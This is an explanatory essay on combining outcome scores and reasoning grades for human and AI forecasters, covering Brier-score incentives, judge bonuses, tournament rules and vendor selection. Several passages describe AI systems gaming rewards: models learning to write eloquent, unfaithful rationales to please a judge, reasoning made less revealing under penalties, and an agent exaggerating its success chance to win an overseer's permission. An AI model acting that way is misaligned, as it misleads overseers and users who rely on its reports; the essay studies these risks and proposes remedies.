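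### Learning to please the judge

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, warns that a model rewarded for plausible steps may "learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable". This can happen in forecasting even if the judge reads carefully, because the written reasoning doesn't show how the model arrived at its forecast.

Suppose two policies, meaning two ways for a model to answer, both copy the market price on every question. The plain policy states that it copied the price, while the eloquent policy writes an argument about the budget deal and the polls. The reward is the negative Brier score plus 0.2 times the judge's score, which ranges from 0 to 1. If 20% is the right probability for the coalition question, the averages are as follows.

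| | Plain policy | Eloquent policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecast** | 20% | 20% |
| **Stated reason** | The market price | The deal and the polls |
| **Average Brier score** | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| **Judge's score** | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| **Average reward** | −0.08 | +0.02 |

The two policies always have the same Brier score, so grading on outcomes gives neither an advantage. The judge scores the eloquent one 0.10 higher every time, so training will steadily make the model more eloquent and less faithful. Deleting the market price from the prompt would reveal the copying, but the judge is given only the finished text.

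The bonus can also make up for worse forecasts. Since the Brier score squares errors, an advantage of 0.10 offsets an error of √0.10, or about 32 percentage points. The eloquent policy could forecast 50% and still receive a slightly higher reward than the plain one. A smaller bonus would reduce the damage to accuracy, but when two policies have equal Brier scores, any bonus favours the one the judge rates higher.

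Outcome rewards don't favour faithful reasoning either. *Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes how models trained only on market returns can memorize which shares have done well and invent reasons for buying them. But unlike a grade on reasoning, an outcome reward gives such a model no extra credit for making the invented reasons more convincing.

In 2024, Wen and colleagues trained language models on human approval of their answers to reading comprehension questions and programming problems, then gave people a few minutes to check the answers. Training made the answers more convincing but did not make them correct more often. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. A forecast's rationale is probably harder to check than these answers, since even an expert with unlimited time can't look up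 the right probability.

*Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), a more recent paper, describes training models to write reasoning that a second model uses to solve a problem, and compares two automated judges of that reasoning. The system averaged 51.5% on its tests with a general-purpose language model as the judge, and 54.9% with a judge trained to tell good reasoning from subtly damaged versions. The paper suggests that the general-purpose judge scored fluent reasoning with subtle faults too highly. That fits the earlier evidence, although the lower average could also have come from inconsistent judging.

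Punishing bad reasoning carries a similar risk to rewarding good reasoning. Researchers have found that penalizing a model when its visible reasoning reveals unwanted behaviour can make the reasoning less revealing without stopping the behaviour.

### Remedies and their costs

One way to reduce the risk is to have the judge penalize only faults it can verify, such as an invented quotation or a wrong date, because persuasive writing can't change the result of a source check. But the checks cost money, and a trace can pass all of them without having influenced the forecast. The −1 in the rubric experiment works partly this way, although the judge there also rewards qualities that are more a matter of taste.

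Developers can also use results to decide which criteria the judge should favour. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) presents a method that favours criteria that are met more often when the answer is correct, and adds the resulting score to an outcome reward. For forecasting, this would resemble refitting the EQM weights during training. Finding out which criteria matter takes many resolved questions, and a criterion can stop being useful once the model learns to meet it every time.

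*Trade-R1* uses the judge to adjust the outcome reward instead of adding a separate bonus. The judge gives a score s between 0 and 1 for how well the evidence, reasoning and decision fit together. If the chosen portfolio beats the market, the model's reward is the excess return times (0.5 + s). If the portfolio trails the market, the excess return is negative and is multiplied by (2 − s) instead. Beating the market by 4% therefore earns 2 with the lowest judge score and 6 with the highest, while trailing it by 4% earns −8 with the lowest score and −4 with the highest.

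This limits the credit for luck, but it also encourages a model that can reliably get high marks from the judge to pick the most volatile shares. Suppose it picks a share that is equally likely to gain or lose 4% against the market, and writes a rationale that the judge considers perfect. Its average reward is (6 − 4) / 2 = +1, although its average excess return is zero. If the share is equally likely to gain or lose 8%, the average reward is +2.

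Lee and colleagues also propose having the model forecast related events and rewarding those forecasts separately, which relies less on subjective judgement. If the model says the coalition will survive because the budget deal will hold, it should also give a high probability to the budget passing in November. A model that invented the argument might give a probability that is inconsistent with it or inaccurate. However, someone has to write and resolve the extra questions, and choosing them after the event will favour explanations that fit the outcome.

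Developers could reward faithfulness more directly by adding the removal test to the reward. With five articles, deleting each in turn would take at least six runs per attempt instead of one. The model might also learn to cite whichever article the test is likely to remove.

The most cautious option is to train on outcomes and grade the traces only for evaluation. The model then gets no reward for pleasing the judge, so changes in its traces are better evidence of how training affected its reasoning. The habits in the supply-chain study deserve more attention because the evaluator's marks were not part of the reward. If the rubric had been the reward, an increase from 25% to 96% would have shown only that the model had learned to satisfy it.

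If developers keep the grades out of training, the model can't learn from questions that will resolve in 2040 or never, which are the questions where process supervision could help most. Developers also have to wait for enough outcomes to overcome the noise, and they leave faults in the traces that a judge could have helped to remove. The separation is rarely complete, though. A team that trains ten versions and releases the one whose traces get the best grades is still selecting for high grades, but far less strongly than if every training step rewarded them.

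## Combining the two grades

The simplest way to combine the two grades is to add them, with a weight w that sets how much the reasoning counts:

total loss = Brier score + w × reasoning penalty.

Lower is better. Whether forecasters still have a reason to be honest depends on what triggers the penalty.

### How a penalty can distort the forecast

If a grader deducts a flat 0.05 for a rationale without sources, a forecaster who cites nothing loses the same amount whether she says 20% or 80%, so she still does best by stating the probability she believes. *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (2013), a paper on scoring peer reviewers, gives the general rule that a strictly proper score stays strictly proper if you add a constant to it or multiply it by a positive number. The penalty can differ from one rationale to another, as long as it doesn't change with the stated probability.

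Suppose the organiser wants to discourage overconfidence, so the rubric deducts 0.01 for any probability above 90%. Suppose also that a forecaster believes an event has a 95% chance of happening.

| She states | Expected Brier score | Penalty | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **95%** | 0.0475 | 0.01 | 0.0575 |
| **90%** | 0.0500 | 0 | 0.0500 |

She does better by saying 90%, as does anyone else who is more than 90% sure but not certain, because reporting 90% instead of their true belief p loses them only (p − 0.9)², which is less than 0.01. Someone who believes 91% and someone who believes 99% will both report 90%, so a user can't tell them apart. An organiser who worries about overconfidence would do better to switch to the log score.

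Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, analysed a more general version of the problem. In one example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain before choosing between the town park and a banquet hall, and the forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Boutilier's remedy is a payment that offsets the forecaster's stake, so that the total is a proper score again. To set the payment, the mayor has to know how much the forecaster stands to gain. A tournament organiser knows exactly how large her penalty is, but offsetting it would be the same as abolishing it.

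The distortion is easier to correct if the penalty rises steadily with the reported probability. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) derive a formula for how far a report moves when a second payoff depends on it. Under the Brier score, the shift is about half the slope of that payoff. If each extra percentage point reduces the payoff by 0.001, forecasters will report five points less than they believe, and a user who knows the rule can add the five points back. The user can't recover the original beliefs when a threshold has led forecasters with different beliefs to report the same number. Small distortions are also hard to detect from outcomes, since detecting a distortion half as large takes about four times as many outcomes.

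A threshold can still be useful for making a decision. In the running example from Lovén and Tarkoma, an AI agent receives a Brier score for its stated chance of succeeding at a task, plus permission to act if that chance is high enough. The overseer wants to approve agents with at least a 40% chance, and permission is worth 0.09 to the agent. An agent at 40% will exaggerate by up to √0.09, or 30 percentage points, to get permission, so the overseer should set the threshold at 70%. Agents at 40% or more will meet it, and the others won't, because they would lose more on the Brier score by exaggerating than they would gain from permission. The overseer approves the right agents but can't use their reports as probabilities, because an agent at 45% and one at 65% both report 70%.

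Real rubrics can depend on the forecast probability too. The EQM composite, for example, can do so through its Extreme Confidence marker. Karvetski and colleagues didn't pay forecasters for good markers, so the forecasters had no reason to adjust their forecasts to improve them. If a tournament added the composite to its Brier scores, one standard deviation of Extreme Confidence would worsen a forecaster's score by 0.019, as much as an error of √0.019 (about 14 percentage points). A clever forecaster might keep her probability and soften her wording instead, which wouldn't worsen her score.

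One fix is to hide the probability from whoever grades the text, as the Good Judgment Project did, but then the grader can't notice when the text and the number don't match. If the organiser adds a penalty for mismatches, the forecaster has a reason to choose whichever number she can defend best. If she believes 30% but can only write a good case for 20%, she will say 20% as soon as the mismatch penalty exceeds 0.01. It seems hard to design a single score that gets forecasters both to report what they believe and to write text that matches the number. One compromise is to have a second reader look for mismatches and send the text back for correction, without deducting points.

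### Where the effort goes

Even if a reasoning penalty gives forecasters no incentive to misreport their probabilities, it can make those probabilities less accurate, because time spent on the rationale may reduce the time spent on research. Suppose an extra hour of research improves a forecaster's expected Brier score by 0.002, while an extra hour of editing lowers her reasoning penalty by 0.05. If the penalty's weight, w, is above 0.04, the hour of editing improves her combined score more than the hour of research does.

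*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models this kind of choice for employees with several tasks. Its leading example is paying teachers by their students' test results. Critics of such schemes feared that teachers would neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. In the model, the bonus for one task should be smaller when the other tasks competing for the employee's attention are harder to measure. Sometimes a fixed wage is best, even if one of the tasks is easy to measure.

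In forecasting, the model suggests that when outcomes are scarce, an organiser should also cut the bonus for good rationales, because little else is rewarding the research. Organisers will be tempted to do the opposite and pay for good rationales instead of outcomes.

The argument holds only if the two tasks compete. But writing a rationale can improve the forecast, for instance if the forecaster notices while writing that she has no base rate. In the Good Judgment Project's experiment, the hybrid group's forecasts were about as accurate as those of the group graded only on outcomes, so giving the process half the weight doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

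### Reasoning as early evidence of skill

An organiser can also use a reasoning score to estimate how good a forecaster is, without paying the forecaster for the score. This is most useful at the start, when the forecaster has no track record, which *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* calls the cold start problem.

Suppose skill varies between forecasters with a variance of 1, and a reasoning score correlates with it at .55, the figure for the EQM composite across ACE seasons. Knowing the score leaves a variance of 1 − .55², or about 0.70. Suppose also that luck adds a variance of 20 to the result of each question, measured on the same scale. After n questions, the best estimate of skill is a weighted average of what the reasoning score predicted and what the outcomes show, with

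weight on outcomes = 0.70 / (0.70 + 20/n).

| Resolved questions | Weight on outcomes | Weight on the reasoning score's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| **10** | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| **29** | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **100** | 0.78 | 0.22 |

A forecaster whose reasoning score is one standard deviation above average has a predicted skill of +0.55. If her results on ten questions average one standard deviation below the mean, her estimated skill is 0.74 × 0.55 − 0.26 × 1 ≈ +0.15, still slightly above average. If her results stay that bad for 100 questions, the estimate falls to −0.66.

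The noise figure of 20 is an assumption, and it may be too low. When *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* split a tournament's questions into two sets of 94, the same measure of skill correlated at only .36 to .40 between them. If everyone had answered every question, a correlation that low would imply a variance from luck of about 150 per question, and outcomes would then get a weight of only 0.32 after 100 questions. But people chose which questions to answer, so the true variance is probably below 150.

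The same tournament gives a rough idea of how soon a track record becomes the better predictor. Intelligence tests and similar measures were useful at first, but past performance predicted accuracy better once 20 questions had resolved. For about the first 40 questions, the most informative part of past performance was how many forecasts a person had made, and their accuracy became more informative only later. The early estimate for a new forecaster may therefore need to include how many forecasts she makes as well as her reasoning.

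The formula also assumes that questions are independent and that skill stays constant. The second assumption is wrong for an AI system whose developer replaces the underlying model. The .55 is a correlation with measured accuracy, which isn't quite the same as skill, and it comes from people who weren't trying to score well on the markers.

A drop in the correlation could matter most. Suppose forecasters learn to write for the score and the correlation falls to .20. The weight on outcomes after ten questions rises only from 0.26 to 0.32, but the forecaster's predicted skill falls from +0.55 to +0.20, and her estimate after ten bad questions falls from +0.15 to −0.19. An organiser who still uses the old correlation will keep a forecaster whose skill they should doubt.

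### Five ways to use both grades

Most organisers don't need a single total and can use the two grades for different purposes. Some ways of doing this give forecasters much less incentive to misstate their probabilities than others.

| Design | Purpose | Effect on the stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| **Minimum standard for rationales** | Exclude forecasts that nobody can examine | None, if a rationale can pass with any number |
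| **Separate leaderboards** | Reward explanations that help other people | None directly |
| **Audits of a random sample** | Deter invented sources and false accounts of the method | None, if auditors check facts |
| **Weights in aggregation** | Improve a crowd's forecast | Small, unless forecasters want influence |
| **Reasoning grades only where no outcome will come** | Judge distant or causal forecasts | Large, if the grade depends on the number |

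As a minimum standard for AI systems, the rules of Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* (2026) require a bot to post a comment explaining its reasoning with each forecast. In a 2024 tournament, Metaculus didn't score such comments, but a forecast counted only if it had one. This is about the safest design for keeping probabilities honest, though a bot can meet the requirement with boilerplate. An older tournament for people required at least three comments to qualify for certain prizes, which is even easier to do without saying anything useful.

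Metaculus also has separate leaderboards. According to its *Medals FAQ*, users can win medals for accuracy, comments or question writing. It ranks commenters by an h-index, so a score of 10 means that someone has written ten comments with at least ten upvotes each. The post *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* points out that people who compete only on relative accuracy do better by keeping good arguments and new evidence to themselves, which is a good reason to reward comments as well. Separate boards also let forecasters specialise in what they do well. This fits a recommendation from Holmstrom and Milgrom, who found that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another.

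Audits work better on facts than on beliefs. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models an audit in which a misreport is more likely to be caught the further it is from the forecaster's belief. Suppose the chance of detection is the square of the distance between report and belief, and the fine is 3, three times the worst possible Brier score. In the overconfidence example, the expected fine for shading from 95% to 90% is 3 × 0.05² = 0.0075, which exactly cancels the benefit. Even with such a large fine, anyone whose belief was closer to 90% would still gain by shading. It is also unclear how an auditor would learn what a forecaster believed.

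An invented source is much easier to prove. If auditors check 5% of rationales and catch 80% of the inventions in them, a fine of 0.25 averages 0.01 per invention. Organisers should keep these fines out of the published Brier scores so that users can still see how accurate the forecasts were.

Crude weights may be enough for aggregating forecasts. In the tournament that *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* describes, the crowd's average daily Brier score was 0.271 without weights and 0.239 with weights based only on tests that people took before forecasting. The most elaborate weights, which added a statistical model of past accuracy, brought it to 0.236. Reasoning scores could provide early weights, as the tests did. They would preferably be averaged over each person's rationales, since the markers on individual forecasts did little to improve the ACE crowds' forecasts.

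### Choosing an AI forecasting system

A company choosing an AI vendor to buy forecasts from should give more weight to the outcome score than to the reasoning grade, because live questions are plentiful and fluent rationales reveal little about an AI system's accuracy. In spring 2026, Metaculus had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. That many questions is enough to rule out weak systems, but probably not to separate the best few, since it took about 660 to tell forecasters A and B apart.

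The company can use reasoning checks to choose among the finalists. It should compare each system's forecasts with market prices, then take a random sample of forecasts, check their sources, and rerun those forecasts with key articles removed. If two systems are equally accurate but only one changes its forecast and explanation when the evidence changes, that one is the better buy. A pleasant writing style should count only if the company's staff will read the rationales.

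Vendors could game the outcome score by entering many versions and advertising the winner. With 20 equally good versions and independent luck, luck would improve the winner's score by about 1.9 standard errors on average. Metaculus allows each user only one prize-eligible bot, which helps if vendors don't open more accounts. A vendor could also have a separate model write attractive rationales for finished forecasts, or sell a cheaper system than the one it entered. Metaculus requires bot makers to be willing to share their code or a description of how the bot works. A buyer should ask for more than a description, including logs and the right to repeat the tests after each update.

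### Running a human tournament

In a tournament with questions that resolve within months, the organiser should award the main prizes based on outcomes and show forecasters their Brier scores regularly. She can require a short rationale as a condition of entry and offer a separate prize for comments. During the first 20 or 30 questions, she can use reasoning scores to weight the crowd forecast or decide whom to invite to a team. She should probably not pay forecasters for high reasoning scores, or publish the exact scoring formula while she depends on it.

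The comment prize is the easiest part to game. Friends can trade upvotes, and a forecaster can choose popular questions so that more people read her comments. Competitors may also copy the forecast in a good comment, which gives its author a reason to delay posting it. In its 2024 bot tournament, Metaculus hid rationales until each question closed. Doing the same in a human tournament would protect authors, but their comments would appear too late to help anyone else forecast.

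AI-written rationales are a newer difficulty. Metaculus lets people in its human competitions use AI tools, as long as the final submission reflects their own decisions and understanding. An auditor can't tell from polished text whether it does. She could pick a few forecasters at random and ask each one what news would move their forecast by ten points, and in which direction. This would take a few minutes per person, and someone who understands her own forecast should find it easy.

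### Judging a forecast for 2050

Suppose a defence ministry asks several teams for the probability that a country will conduct its first nuclear test before 2050. The ministry needs to act on the answer now, before the outcome is known, so the grade for reasoning has to count for more than the grade for outcomes.

This is also where a badly designed rubric does the most harm. In the overconfidence example, the forecaster moved only as far as 90% because a larger change would have worsened her expected Brier score too much. With no outcome to score, she can report a probability she doesn't believe without that penalty. If the graders slightly prefer moderate numbers, a team that believes 5% has a reason to report 20%. The ministry should therefore set a word limit and have several independent readers grade the evidence and argument without seeing the probability. Someone else can then check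 whether the probability fits the evidence and argument.

Some checks don't depend on the grader's taste. A team that gives 30% to a test before 2050 can't consistently give 35% to one before 2035. The ministry can also ask about earlier steps, such as whether a particular government will expel inspectors next year, and score those answers against the outcomes. Reciprocal scoring can show whether teams that work separately reach similar numbers, though they may share an error. EQM scores need more caution, because Karvetski and colleagues fitted the weights to questions that resolved within months. In their model for forecasters, the second-largest positive weight is for discussing how much time is left, and such discussion is unlikely to be as informative with more than two decades to go.

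A flat fee for work that meets a published standard seems better than a prize for the best essay. The ministry could add a payment based on the Brier score in 2050, but at 5% interest, $1,000 paid in 24 years is worth only about $310 today, and the forecasters may doubt that anyone will remember to pay them. The ministry should still archive the forecasts, since storing them costs almost nothing and someone may want to score them.

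Teams could game this design by learning the graders' views on nuclear policy and writing to please them, so the ministry should choose readers who disagree with one another. It should also write the short-term questions itself, because a team that picks its own can choose easy ones with little bearing on 2050.
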